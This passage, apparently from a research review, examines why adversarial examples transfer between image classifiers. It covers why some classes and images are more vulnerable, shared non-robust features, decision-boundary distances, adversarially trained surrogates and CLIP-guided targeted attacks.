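Across all the datasets that Karunanayake and colleagues tested, the images with the lowest percentages were on average 34.5% more susceptible to attack than randomly selected ones. They also found that the measure carries over between network architectures, so an attacker could compute it on a surrogate and use it to choose images for an attack on an unseen victim. Their new attack, which uses the measure to select inputs, outperformed conventional query-based attacks by 30.4%, but it also sends queries to the victim, so this gain is not evidence about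 transfer alone. The results in their abstract are for whole datasets, not individual classes.

In the 2025 doctoral thesis *Adversarial and Out-of-Distribution Perspectives on Deep Neural Network Robustness*, Karunanayake concludes that some inputs are "inherently more susceptible". The zero gradient percentage can't fully support the word "inherently", because the gradient depends on the model as much as on the image. If the model gives the true class a probability of 99.9%, every wrong class has a tiny weight in the cross-entropy gradient, and many entries will probably fall below the fixed threshold and count as zero. The zero gradient percentage may therefore largely measure the model's confidence, as the probability ratio does.

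### Splitting the variance

These correlations don't show whether the class or the image accounts for the vulnerability. Suppose every beagle photograph had a probability ratio near 0.5 and a high transfer score, while every bus photograph had a ratio near 0.01 and a low score. The ratio would predict the scores very well across the two classes but wouldn't help identify which beagle photographs were more fragile than others. To test whether it predicts fragility within a class, researchers would have to subtract the class average from each image's ratio and score before computing the correlation.

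The scores themselves allow a more direct answer. Write s_ki for the score of image i in class k, s̄_k for the average of the n_k images in that class, and s̄ for the average of all N images. The variance of the scores then splits exactly into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k}\sum_{i}(s_{ki}-\bar s)^2 \;=\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k} n_k(\bar s_k-\bar s)^2}_{\text{between classes}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k}\sum_{i}(s_{ki}-\bar s_k)^2}_{\text{within classes}}$$

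The first part is the variance that would remain if every image had the average score of its class. The second is the variance of the images around those averages. Here are two invented cases, each with four foxes and four buses:

| | Fox scores | Bus scores | Between classes | Within classes | Share between classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All foxes fairly vulnerable | 19, 20, 20, 21 | 9, 10, 10, 11 | 25 | 0.5 | 98% |
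| One fragile fox | 12, 13, 13, 42 | 9, 10, 10, 11 | 25 | 81 | 24% |

Foxes average 20 and buses 10 in both cases, so a table of per-class success rates would be identical. In the first case, an attacker who knows the class can predict almost exactly how well an image will transfer. In the second, three of the foxes are only slightly more vulnerable than the buses, and without the fourth the fox average would fall from 20 to 12.7.

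The split of variance between and within classes needs two corrections. Even if all 1,000 classes were equally vulnerable, about 5% of the variance among the 19,025 images would fall between classes by chance, so only a share well above that is evidence of a class effect. The variance within classes also includes luck in the attack, such as an easy target class. Repeating the attacks on the same images with new targets would show how much of the within-class variance comes from differences between the images.

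Class and image vulnerability can have a common cause even if one of them accounts for a large share of the differences in how often images are fooled. In the two-class theory of Xu and colleagues, the spread-out class does worse because more of its images lie near or beyond the threshold. *Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training* (2023) builds on a similar model and argues that the predicted class probability can estimate how vulnerable an image is. The class is then vulnerable because it contains more fragile images, though many of its images may be safe.

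No one appears to have published how much of an image's vulnerability to transferred attacks comes from its class and how much from the image itself. Both probably contribute substantially. Adversarial examples made from canine images transferred almost twice as often as those made from bird images, a difference too large for a few unusual photographs to explain. Sharpening, however, changed the transfer rate without changing any image's class. Ozbulak and colleagues left the role of classes to future work, and their later study of animal groups reported totals for each group. Separating the two effects would require no new attacks, because they released the statistics for every source image.

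## Why different models make the same mistakes

A class can be vulnerable on many models only if the models share a weakness that affects it. The success rate alone can't reveal such a weakness, because it is the same whether both models classify a cat as a dog or one classifies it as a dog and the other as a frog. *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes these two cases.

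### Same wrong class or a different one

Waseda and colleagues kept only images that both the surrogate and the victim model classified correctly and whose adversarial examples fooled the surrogate. They then sorted the victim's predictions on those examples into three groups: the correct class (unfooled), the same wrong class as the surrogate (a "same mistake"), and another wrong class (a "different mistake").

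The experiments used three datasets of ten classes each: Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and STL-10, which has larger photographs but only 5,000 for training. The models were four small networks for Fashion-MNIST, and VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 for the other two datasets. Each architecture was trained three times, twice from the same initial weights. Earlier snapshots of the surrogate also served as victims. The attacks were ten-step and one-step PGD, both targeted and untargeted, on 2,000 images.

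Most of the victims' errors were same mistakes. A separate targeted PGD attack on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, with VGG-16 as the victim, gives exact counts:

| Surrogate | ResNet-18 not fooled | VGG-16 not fooled | Different mistake | Same mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 414 | 3,910 | 250 | 426 |
| ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 together | 1,988 | 1,954 | 216 | 842 |

When ResNet-18 was the only surrogate, 4,586 adversarial examples fooled it. VGG-16 classified 85.3% of these correctly, made the same mistake as ResNet-18 on 9.3% and made a different one on 5.5%. So when VGG-16 was fooled, it chose the same wrong class as ResNet-18 63% of the time, compared with 11% if it had picked among the nine wrong classes at random. Natural similarity between classes, such as cats and dogs, explains much less of this agreement than it could in an untargeted attack, because the attacker drew the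 target classes at random.

Attacking two surrogates at once doubled the number of same mistakes. Waseda and colleagues also report that it reduced different mistakes, as it should if the attack keeps only patterns that several models use. The number of different mistakes fell from 250 to 216, but their share of the examples that fooled ResNet-18 rose from 5.5% to 7.2%, because far fewer examples fooled it in the two-surrogate attack.

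### Distance between decision boundaries

A perturbation that barely fools the surrogate may stop short of the victim's decision boundary, the surface where its answer changes. Waseda and colleagues measured this with a distance that comes from Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*:

$$\mathrm{Dist}(f_s, f_v) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left|\, d(f_s, x_i) - d(f_v, x_i) \,\right|$$

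Here d(f, x) is the length of the shortest step from x, in the direction of the surrogate's gradient, that changes model f's answer. If the surrogate's boundary is 0.3 away and the victim's is 0.4 away, a step of 0.35 fools only the surrogate and a step of 0.5 fools both.

The decision boundaries of different models are often close together. On handwritten digits, Tramèr and colleagues found that an ordinary network's boundary was on average 1.64 away from the image in the adversarial direction, while the gap between that boundary and another network's was only 0.32. Their attack moved each image by 5, far enough to cross both boundaries.

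In the main experiments of Waseda and colleagues, the share of same mistakes fell as this distance grew, with correlations stronger than −0.90 for every surrogate shown. The share of same mistakes also had a correlation above 0.99 with the overall success rate, but a high correlation is expected here because same mistakes make up most of the successes.

Nearly identical models still made different mistakes. On STL-10, the one-step targeted attack caused different mistakes on about 20% of the examples even when the surrogate and victim had the same architecture and initial weights. A model and an earlier snapshot of itself also made different mistakes. With a larger perturbation budget, the models made the same mistake more often, but the share of different mistakes stayed constant or rose. Close boundaries therefore explain why a victim makes an error, but not which wrong class it predicts.

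### Non-robust features

The most influential explanation of shared errors comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the class. It is non-robust if an attacker with the allowed set of changes S can reverse this:

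$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,y\, f(x)\,\right] > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\,\min_{\delta \in S}\; y\, f(x+\delta)\,\right] < 0$$

Suppose a faint texture measures +0.1 on average in cats and −0.1 in dogs, and an attacker can change it by up to 0.2. The texture helps to classify clean images, so training rewards a network for using it. But the attacker can give a typical cat image the average value for dogs. Two networks trained on similar data will probably both use the texture, and then the same perturbation fools both.

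To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each training image until an ordinary model predicted a chosen wrong class, and then relabelled the image as that class. To a person, the new training set looks entirely mislabelled. They trained a new network on this set and tested it on normal, correctly labelled images. When the wrong classes were chosen at random, the network reached 63.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%.

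A little of this accuracy may come from robust features that the perturbation also changes. A stricter version of the experiment rules that out by giving each class a fixed wrong label, for example by perturbing every cat image towards "dog" and labelling it "dog". A network that learned the visible shape of a cat from this set would classify real cats as dogs. Accuracy was still 43.7%, so the perturbations must have contained real information about the wrong class.

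The evidence for the link to transfer is weaker. Ilyas and colleagues used a ResNet-50 to make the strict dataset, then trained five architectures on it. The architectures that learned most from it were also the ones that ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled most often, as the theory predicts, but this is only five data points. Not all adversarial examples work this way, either. The computer scientist Preetum Nakkiran, whom they cite, constructed examples that do not transfer and from which a new network learns nothing useful.

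### One image with features of two classes

Shared features directly explain why models make the same mistake. Waseda and colleagues argue that shared features can also explain different mistakes, if an image contains non-robust features of two wrong classes and the models weight them differently. If those classes are dog and frog, a model that relies more on the dog features predicts dog, and one that relies more on the frog features predicts frog.

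The supplement to *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* proves a two-class version of this, which also works with only four features. Suppose each feature is +1 for the true class. Model A weights them 1, 2, 3 and 4, and model B weights them 4, 3, 2 and 1. Both scores are 10, so both models are correct. If an attacker reverses the first two features, A's score becomes −1 − 2 + 3 + 4 = 4 and B's becomes −4 − 3 + 2 + 1 = −4, so only B is wrong, although both models use the same features.

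To test the idea on real networks, Waseda and colleagues extended the relabelling experiment. They perturbed each training image so that one model would predict a random class Y1 and another model a different random class Y2, by minimising the sum of the two losses. On CIFAR-10 this worked for both models at once on 95.4% of the images with ResNet-18 and VGG-16, and on 92.0% with two ResNet-18 networks that had started from the same weights. They then labelled the whole set either with Y1 or with Y2 and trained new networks on each version:

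| Models attacked | Labels in the new training set | Accuracy of a new ResNet-18 | Accuracy of a new VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 and VGG-16 | Y1, the class meant for ResNet-18 | 51.3% | 53.9% |
| ResNet-18 and VGG-16 | Y2, the class meant for VGG-16 | 10.2% | 71.0% |
| Two ResNet-18 networks | Y1, the class meant for the first | 50.1% | 54.1% |
| Two ResNet-18 networks | Y2, the class meant for the second | 59.2% | 58.9% |

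Seven of the eight accuracies are far above the 10% expected from guessing, so the same images contained features of both wrong classes. The paper also counts the eighth, 10.2%, as above chance, but with 10,000 test images it is indistinguishable from guessing. Either a ResNet-18 can hardly use the features that fool VGG-16, which would fit the theory, or the training failed in that case.

The experiment shows that different mistakes can arise in this way, but not that they usually do. The attackers built these images to carry two sets of features, while an ordinary attack aims at one class or at none in particular. Different mistakes might also arise because each victim model switches to its own second-choice class, as seems to have happened with many errors on ImageNet. Waseda and colleagues leave open whether there is another mechanism.

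### A hundred kinds of aircraft

CIFAR-10 has few classes, and some of them have little in common. The supplement to *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* therefore repeats the sorting on FGVC-Aircraft, a dataset of 10,000 photographs of aircraft in 100 variants, such as the Boeing 737-700. With so many similar classes, two models' predictions can differ in many more ways.

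Untargeted attacks still often led both models to make the same mistake. Waseda and colleagues take this as a sign of strong class-specific features, but it may only mean that both models have the same nearest variant for each aircraft. Targeted attacks with random targets are again the better test. When PGD examples made on ResNet-18 fooled VGG-16, the two models agreed on the wrong variant 6.0% of the time. That is far below the 63% on CIFAR-10, but random guessing would give only 1% here. On both datasets, the models agreed about six times as often as chance would predict.

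When the surrogate and the victim made different mistakes under the one-step untargeted attack, they still tended to choose two variants from the same manufacturer, much as attacked dogs in ImageNet mostly remain dogs. The targeted version caused more disagreements in which the two variants came from different manufacturers. These results don't show which variants had the most images misclassified, and about 33 test photographs per variant would have been too few for a reliable ranking.

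### The difference between two class means

Tramèr and colleagues give an argument that ties shared weakness to particular pairs of classes, and it needs no surrogate at all. Let μ_a and μ_b be the average images of two classes, D the distance between them, m their midpoint and u the direction from μ_b to μ_a, scaled to length 1. A simple linear classifier has its weights along u and its threshold midway:

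$$f(x) = u \cdot (x - m)$$

It predicts class a if f(x) is positive and class b if it is negative. At the mean of class a the score is D/2. If an attacker moves that image a distance s towards the other mean, the score becomes

$$f(\mu_a - s\,u) = \frac{D}{2} - s$$

so the prediction changes as soon as s exceeds D/2. Means that are 4 apart need a shift of 2, and means that are 10 apart need a shift of 5.

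Now take another linear model with weights w, also of length 1, whose boundary passes through the same midpoint. Let c = w · u be the cosine of the angle between the two models' weights. The same shift gives

$$f_w(\mu_a - s\,u) = w \cdot \left(\frac{D}{2}\,u - s\,u\right) = c\left(\frac{D}{2} - s\right)$$

This score changes sign at the same point for every model with positive c, so a shift of just over D/2 fools them all, even if they differ a great deal. An attacker who knew a model's w could reach its boundary with a shift of only cD/2 by moving straight towards it. If the means are 10 apart and c = 0.5, the direct attack needs a shift of 2.5 and the common one needs 5. Images away from the class mean need more or less than D/2, depending on the model, but these differences average out over the class.

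A neural network's last layer is linear, but it works on internal features φ(x) rather than pixels. The shift still fools the network if φ turns it into a movement along the difference between the two class means in feature space. Tramèr and colleagues state a condition for this, which limits how far the movement may deviate from that direction. Their proof underestimates the worst-case effect of this deviation, bounding it by 1 − c instead of √(1 − c²). When c is 0.5, the bound is 0.5 but should be 0.87. The argument for linear models doesn't depend on this bound.

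They tested the shift on the digits 3 and 7, moving every image by 4 towards the other digit's mean:

| Model | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on shifted images | Alignment c in the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% | 0.55 |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% | 0.51 |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% | 0.68 |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% | 0.79 |

Although the convolutional network had the best alignment, it was the most resistant to the shift, because its features did not preserve the shift's direction. Most image classifiers today are convolutional networks or transformers, so the class-mean argument probably explains less about them than about linear models.

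### When transfer fails

Two accurate but fragile models do not necessarily share their adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues showed this with a dataset they made. They first trained a linear and a quadratic model on ordinary 3s and 7s, and more than 60% of the adversarial examples transferred between the models. Then they altered two pixels at the centre of every image so that the pixels had opposite signs in a 3 and the same sign in a 7.

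The product of the two pixels now identifies the digit perfectly. A quadratic model can use this product, but a linear model can't, because it can only add pixels up and neither pixel is informative alone. The linear model therefore kept using the shape of the digit, while the quadratic model switched to the product. Both remained easy to fool, but neither model's adversarial examples worked on the other, so an attacker had to combine two perturbations to fool both.

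Real models can also differ enough to hinder transfer. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) attacked networks trained with different objectives, such as predicting labels or filling in hidden parts of an image, and found that examples made under one objective transferred poorly to networks trained with the others. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found that transfer between detectors of fake images depended on what the detectors had in common. A shared network design mattered more for one attack, while shared pretraining and training data mattered more for another.

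Attacks can transfer between models whose internal representations are not identical. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) proves for a simple model that rotating all the internal features together leaves the best attack directions unchanged, because only the angles between features matter. When these angles were only partly similar across models, 33% of the attacks transferred.

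### Predictions about classes

The class-mean argument predicts that a class is vulnerable on many models if its mean lies close to that of another class. This resembles the ranking of classes by distance, but it also gives a reason for transfer, because the means belong to the data and not to any one model. The theory of non-robust features instead predicts that a class should be vulnerable if different models recognise it mainly by the same patterns and a small perturbation can reverse those patterns. This could happen even if the mean of the class is far from every other mean.

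Waseda and colleagues, Tramèr and colleagues and Ilyas and colleagues do not report success rates by source class, so their work does not test either prediction directly. Waseda and colleagues suggest that non-robust features explain why robustness differs between classes after adversarial training, but they offer this as an interpretation of other people's results. A proper test would measure, for each class, the distance to the nearest mean and the accuracy a model reaches from non-robust features alone, then compare both with the per-class success rates on several victim models.

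### Transfer between adversarially trained models

If non-robust features were the only cause of transfer, an adversarially trained model should be a poor surrogate, because it has learned to ignore them. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, found the opposite in December 2025. They adversarially trained 36 architectures for ImageNet with a budget of 2/255. For the transfer tests they used four small architectures as surrogates and eight large ones as victims, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. The attack had a budget of 16/255. The clean accuracies and the last column below are calculated from their results for each model:

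| Surrogate | Victim | Victim's accuracy, clean | Victim's accuracy, attacked | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 78.3% | 32.9% | 58% |
| Adversarially trained | Ordinary | 78.3% | 26.6% | 66% |
| Ordinary | Adversarially trained | 64.3% | 48.1% | 25% |
| Adversarially trained | Adversarially trained | 64.3% | 13.2% | 80% |

Adversarially trained models resist adversarial examples made on ordinary surrogates fairly well but are very vulnerable to examples made on other adversarially trained models. Ordinary surrogates were more effective than adversarially trained ones only against some ordinary models, mostly those with closely related architectures. For instance, examples made on an ordinary DenseNet-121 reduced the accuracy of an ordinary DenseNet-201 to 8.5%, while examples made on an adversarially trained DenseNet-121 reduced it to 12.0%.

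Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarially trained models all rely on the meaningful parts of an object, so an attack on those parts works on all of them. In one photograph of an ostrich, such a model was most sensitive to the head, body and legs, while an ordinary model depended more on feather texture and background. A few pictures are weak evidence for this explanation, but it is compatible with the theory of non-robust features, because whether a feature is robust depends on the perturbation budget. Features that survive the 2/255 budget used in training may well fail at 16/255, which is eight times as large.

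Wang, Zheng and colleagues argue in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (July 2026) that an untargeted attack with a perturbation budget as large as 16/255 may succeed by damaging the picture rather than by finding a weakness that the models share. They therefore use a budget of 4/255 and only images that every model classifies correctly. They compare four ordinary classifiers with four adversarially trained ones.

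For each model they drew a sensitivity map, which marks every pixel value as +1 or −1 according to the sign of the gradient, or as 0 if the gradient is tiny. The maps of ordinary models had almost nothing in common with each other or with those of the adversarially trained models. The adversarially trained models had similar maps, even across architectures. Transfer followed the same pattern, but the rates were low. PGD succeeded on 5.8% of the images on average between adversarially trained models, and on 0.4% from an ordinary ResNet-50 to an adversarially trained one. At 16/255, the average between adversarially trained models rose to 37.2%. The results at the small budget confirm that these models share a weakness, but suggest that the 80% loss above is due in large part to the size of the perturbations.

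A more robust model is not always a better surrogate. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by robustness, chose surrogates from each tenth of the ranking, and found no consistent relation between a surrogate's robustness and the success of its adversarial examples. The correlations for the nine attacks lay between −0.5 and 0.5. This result doesn't contradict the difference between ordinary and adversarially trained surrogates, because every surrogate in the comparison had a defence.

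Neither Awad and colleagues nor Wang, Zheng and colleagues report results by class, and their samples are too small to compare classes, with two images per class in the first study and 500 images in total in the second. In CIFAR-10, cat remained the weakest class and car the strongest under several kinds of adversarial training, which is consistent with a shared weakness. But this evidence comes mainly from white-box attacks, and two models can both be weak on cats without being fooled by the same altered cat image.

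## Classes that are easy or hard to imitate

In a targeted attack, the perturbation has to imitate a class well enough for an unseen model to predict it. Some classes are far easier to imitate than others. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) made one perturbation for each target class and tested it on many victim models. On CIFAR-100, ResNets classified 95.3% of the images with the "bicycle" perturbation as bicycles, but only 14.6% of those with the "road" perturbation as roads. On vision transformers, the "road" perturbation succeeded 93.1% of the time.

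### Describing the target class in words

The surrogate in this study is CLIP, which has two networks. One turns an image into a vector, the other turns text into a vector, and training on billions of captioned images makes the vectors of an image and its caption similar. The attacker can therefore get a vector for the bicycle class from the phrase "a photo of a bicycle", without any bicycle photographs. The attacker needs the victim's list of labels and a public set of other images, but no model trained on the victim's data.

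The attack adds the same pattern T to every image and looks at how the image's vector moves. For an image x with label y, the score of a class c is

$$s_c = \cos\left(E_I(x+T) - E_I(x),\; E_T(c) - E_T(y)\right)$$

E_I and E_T are the image and text networks, and cos is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. A high score means the pattern moves the picture in the same direction as replacing the word "dog" with "bicycle" moves the text. The attacker adjusts T to raise the target's score relative to those of all the other labels. Without this comparison, a pattern could suit "motorcycle" as well as "bicycle", and removing it reduced success on ImageNet from 63–85% to 14–25%, depending on the victim.

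The budget was 32/255, twice the usual limit, and people could often see the perturbations. The table gives the success rates on CIFAR-100, where each column averages several networks of the same design:

| Target class | ResNet | VGG | MobileNet | ShuffleNet | RepVGG | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 95.3% | 90.9% | 95.6% | 85.0% | 94.8% | 97.4% | 96.2% |
| Tiger | 87.0% | 80.5% | 91.5% | 83.6% | 90.4% | 95.2% | 95.2% |
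| Motorcycle | 82.4% | 87.1% | 83.9% | 80.5% | 88.7% | 90.2% | 92.5% |
| Cup | 65.3% | 75.8% | 79.9% | 63.7% | 71.7% | 97.9% | 96.3% |
| Road | 14.6% | 26.5% | 15.5% | 21.2% | 25.6% | 93.1% | 87.1% |

The gap between the easiest and the hardest class is at least 63 points on every convolutional design and less than 10 points on both transformer designs. The five classes are numbers 8, 28, 48, 68 and 88 in the dataset's list, so the researchers probably did not pick them for their results. Five classes are too few to show how common hard classes are, and because each class has only one perturbation, some of the smaller differences may come from chance in the optimization.

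### Why "road" is hard for some victims

Xu, Dai and colleagues suggest that models recognise some classes by robust features that a perturbation can hardly reproduce, such as colours and low-frequency patterns (broad areas that change gradually). This is plausible for roads. A photograph of a road often shows a wide grey band under a pale sky, and changing each pixel value by at most 32 cannot turn a green field grey.

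The results on transformers show that how hard a class is to imitate depends on the victim model as well as the class. The same perturbation failed on most ResNet images but worked on nearly all ViT images, so a small change can supply enough evidence for "road" if the victim relies on the kind of evidence the change adds.

Unlike the other victims, the transformers had a design similar to the surrogate's, since this version of CLIP also uses a vision transformer. They were also the only victims that started from pretrained weights, which the researchers fine-tuned for only seven passes through the data. The design is probably not the main reason, because on ImageNet both kinds of transformer were harder to fool than the ResNets for all five target classes. Pretraining is more likely, because a model that has learned about roads from a large general collection may share more features with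 CLIP than one that has learned about them mainly from CIFAR-100's tiny photographs. The study did not test the effects of design and pretraining separately.

ImageNet also had one hard class among the five. Averaged over seven designs, the attack reached "Labrador retriever" 23.0% of the time, compared with 64.4% for "amphibious vehicle", 67.0% for "jeans", 69.1% for "sombrero" and 69.7% for "hen". The researchers give the same explanation as for roads, but competition between similar classes probably matters more here. A perturbation that pushes the victim toward dogs in general still has to make Labrador score higher than more than a hundred other canine classes. It often came close, with Labrador among the victim's five most likely classes 63.4% of the time. Competition doesn't explain everything, though, since the other four targets reached the top five at least 87% of the time.

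In a similar comparison on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, average success rates for the five target classes ranged from 90.1% for dog to 98.5% for truck. The rate for cat, usually the least robust class, was 96.3%. Because these rates are all so close to 100%, the differences are weak evidence of which class is easiest to imitate.

A class can also look hard to imitate because the attack is flawed. In *CLIP-Guided Generative Networks for Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attacks*, Fang, Kong and colleagues (2024) trained a network that generates a perturbation from a photograph and the text vector of the target. When they trained it further on a single target, success for some classes barely rose or even fell. They blame overfitting, partly because the perturbation sometimes concentrated on a small region of the image. Hiding random patches of the perturbation during this extra training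 raised the success rates.

The text itself contributed modestly to their results. Using text vectors instead of plain label codes raised average success over eight targets by 0.1 to 3.2 points on four victim models. Extra layers that gave the generator more access to the text added another 3.7 to 7.9 points, but they also made the network larger.

Text is a poor guide to classes that are hard to describe in words. Xu, Dai and colleagues tried replacing the text with example images. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, text did about as well as 16 images per class, or better. In a face-recognition task with 83 celebrities, one image per person worked better than text, and four per person raised success above 90%.

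### Imitating a class that the surrogate has never learned

CLIP can represent almost any class that has a name, while an ordinary classifier is limited to a fixed list. In *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer*, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2021) asked whether an ordinary classifier can serve as a surrogate when it shares no classes with the victim. They made 30 broad classes from five ImageNet classes each, then trained two surrogates on 15 of them and six victims on the other 15.

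The attacker first runs ordinary images from the surrogates' classes through the victim model and records its predictions. If the victim classifies most lizards as snakes, the attacker can use "lizard" as a proxy for "snake". The attacker then alters an image so that it resembles a lizard to the surrogates, and hopes that the victim will classify it as a snake. This requires a few queries to the victim beforehand but none while making the adversarial examples.

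Raising the surrogates' output for the proxy class worked badly, with an average success of 13.8% at best. A second attack did much better. It uses small additional classifiers that estimate from a surrogate's internal features whether an image belongs to the proxy class, and it changes the image until the features resemble those of the proxy. The table gives this attack's results for ten of the eleven pairs, averaged over the six victims, with a budget of 16/255:

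| Target class of the victim | Proxy class of the surrogates | Victim gives any wrong answer | Victim predicts the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog (terrier or retriever) | Spaniel | 75.4% | 69.2% |
| Large vehicle | Small vehicle | 75.8% | 65.3% |
| Snake | Lizard | 69.8% | 56.5% |
| Big cat | House cat | 74.1% | 54.1% |
| Beetle | Insect | 68.0% | 32.0% |
| Crab | Turtle | 62.3% | 25.1% |
| Monkey | Mustelid (weasel family) | 63.4% | 13.7% |
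| Clothing | Musical instrument | 42.5% | 8.9% |
| Beetle | Spider | 45.9% | 5.7% |
| Large vehicle | Boat | 59.9% | 2.1% |

With "large vehicle" as the target, the attack's success rate was near the top of the table when the proxy was small vehicles (65.3%) and at the bottom when it was boats (2.1%), even though the victims had labelled many clean boat images as large vehicles. A low success rate therefore doesn't show that a target is hard to imitate, because the attack may succeed easily with another proxy. It also doesn't show that the attack had no effect, since the victims still misclassified 59.9% of the images when boats were the proxy, though almost never as large vehicles.

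Some classes are hard to imitate even when the surrogates include them. In another experiment, the surrogates used the classes of ImageNet and the victims used those of Places365, a dataset of scenes. Eight of the 20 targets existed in both datasets, so the attacker could aim at the class itself. Success rates for these eight ranged from 20.9% for "barn" to 80.8% for "shoe shop". "Campsite" existed only in Places365, so the attacker aimed at ImageNet's "mountain tent" instead. This succeeded 59.5% of the time, more often than attacks on five of the eight shared classes.

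### The best source class changes with the target

These averages combine source classes with very different success rates. When the target was "snake", the attack succeeded on 84% of the monkey images but only 32% of the clothing images. When the target was "beetle", success was highest for terriers, at 51%, and lowest for fungi, at 16%. Each class combines five ImageNet classes and each rate is an average over six victim models, so differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

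No source class was easiest for both targets, and similarity in meaning to the target doesn't predict which source class will be easiest. The victim models' classes included crabs and butterflies, which are closer to beetles than any dog is, yet terriers were the easiest to turn into beetles. The rule that attacked images drift towards nearby classes applies to untargeted attacks, where the model's probabilities determine the new class. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the new class, and success depends on both how far away it is and how much evidence for the original class the perturbation has to overcome.

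Inkawhich and colleagues attribute the differences to unforeseen interactions between the features of the original image and those of the target, which describes the problem more than it explains it. They show the source classes for only two targets, so there could still be a class that is easy to turn into most targets.

### Dense and sparse regions of a class

The choice of destination within the target class may matter too. Gao, Qi and colleagues, in *Perturbation Towards Easy Samples Improves Targeted Adversarial Transferability* (2023), argue that an attacker should aim for regions where the class has many training images close together, because different models agree more there. They prove a bound on the disagreement between two models around an image of the class. Leaving out a logarithmic factor, it has the form

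$$\left\lVert\, \mathbb{E}\left[f_1(x) - f_2(x)\right] \right\rVert_\infty \;\le\; \frac{A}{\sqrt{\rho}} + \gamma$$

f₁(x) and f₂(x) are the two models' lists of class probabilities, and the average is over images of the class in a small neighbourhood. ρ is the density of training images there, γ limits how much the models' average outputs on those images differ, and A depends on the number of classes, the number of dimensions and the size of the neighbourhood. Quadrupling the density halves the first term.

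Such a bound shows that disagreement must be small where the density is high enough, but not that it is large elsewhere. The bound also weakens as the number of dimensions grows, and photographs have thousands. In an experiment with 200 points in two dimensions, three networks did disagree most where the points were sparse.

Measuring density directly is impractical for photographs, so Gao and colleagues look for "easy samples". These are images on which a model whose training was stopped early has both a low loss and a small loss gradient. They prove, under several assumptions about the loss, that training lowers the loss faster in dense regions, so easy samples should tend to lie there.

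They tested the idea on CIFAR-10 by moving images towards either the average output of a target class's easy samples or a randomly chosen anchor from the class. The easy samples gave a higher success rate in all 18 combinations of attack, surrogate and victim, but only by 1.0 to 3.0 points. The gain over the usual cross-entropy loss was at most 0.9 points.

A larger gain came from a generator trained to move images towards easy samples of ten ImageNet classes. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, it succeeded 51.8% of the time on average over seven victim models, against 43.1% for the best earlier generator. Part of this improvement came from a better internal representation of the target classes, since the generator did much worse without it. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, the number of the 450 test images in the upper half of the density scale rose only from 268 to 283. Density in pixel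 space therefore explains little of the attack's success, though density in the models' feature space might explain more.

Gao and colleagues' theory suggests that compact classes should be easier to imitate than scattered ones, at least when the example has to transfer, but they don't test this because they average success over the target classes. Medi, Grabinski and Keuper suggest that cats are easy targets because their images vary so much, which would make scattered classes easier. They could both be right. An attacker trying to fool one known model only needs some part of the target class to be near, and a varied class offers many such parts. But if the example has to fool an unseen model, the attacker needs a part on which the models agree.

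### Counting the errors that a class attracts

Untargeted attacks show which classes a model falls back on when nobody chooses the destination. Medi and colleagues measure this with the Class False Positive Score (CFPS), which is the share of all the model's errors that land in a given class:

$$\mathrm{CFPS}(c) = \frac{\text{images of other classes that the model labels } c}{\text{all images that the model labels wrongly}}$$

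The scores of all classes add up to 1. In this invented example, the test set has 100 images of each class:

| True class | Model answers cat | Model answers deer | Model answers dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 60 | 10 | 30 |
| Deer | 30 | 60 | 10 |
| Dog | 15 | 5 | 80 |
| Errors received | 45 | 15 | 40 |
| CFPS | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.40 |

The model recognises 60% of the cats and 60% of the deer, but it mislabels other images as cats three times as often as it mislabels them as deer. The two classes would look equally weak if judged only by per-class accuracy.

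The definition slightly disadvantages classes that lose many images, because the denominator includes a class's own lost images, which can never count as errors that the class receives. This makes little difference among ten classes, since even the weakest class usually accounts for only about 15% of all errors.

The paper's printed formula for class accuracy is less suitable for the comparison. It counts an image of another class as correct if the model does not assign it to the class in question, so the result also depends on how many images of other classes are wrongly assigned to that class. In the example, the formula gives 72% for cat and 82% for deer. The ordinary accuracy in the table leaves those errors out, so the two can be compared separately.

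Medi and colleagues calculated the score for six adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models. On clean images, the models mistook other classes for plane and cat comparatively often, but rarely for bird, deer or dog, the classes they recognised worst. Cat still had the highest score when the researchers degraded the images with noise, blur, fog and other everyday corruptions. This suggests that the models tend to predict "cat" whenever the evidence is poor, with or without an attacker.

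The same contrast between deer and cat appeared in the white-box attacks described earlier. In the workshop version of the paper, Medi and colleagues conclude that low accuracy doesn't show which classes are easy targets.

### Do the classes that lose images also receive them?

Sun and colleagues found a closer link. In their white-box test, the less robust classes also tended to receive more of the adversarial examples. But they tested only one model, and their confusion tables use training images, so their result is weaker evidence about unseen images than Medi and colleagues' results from six models.

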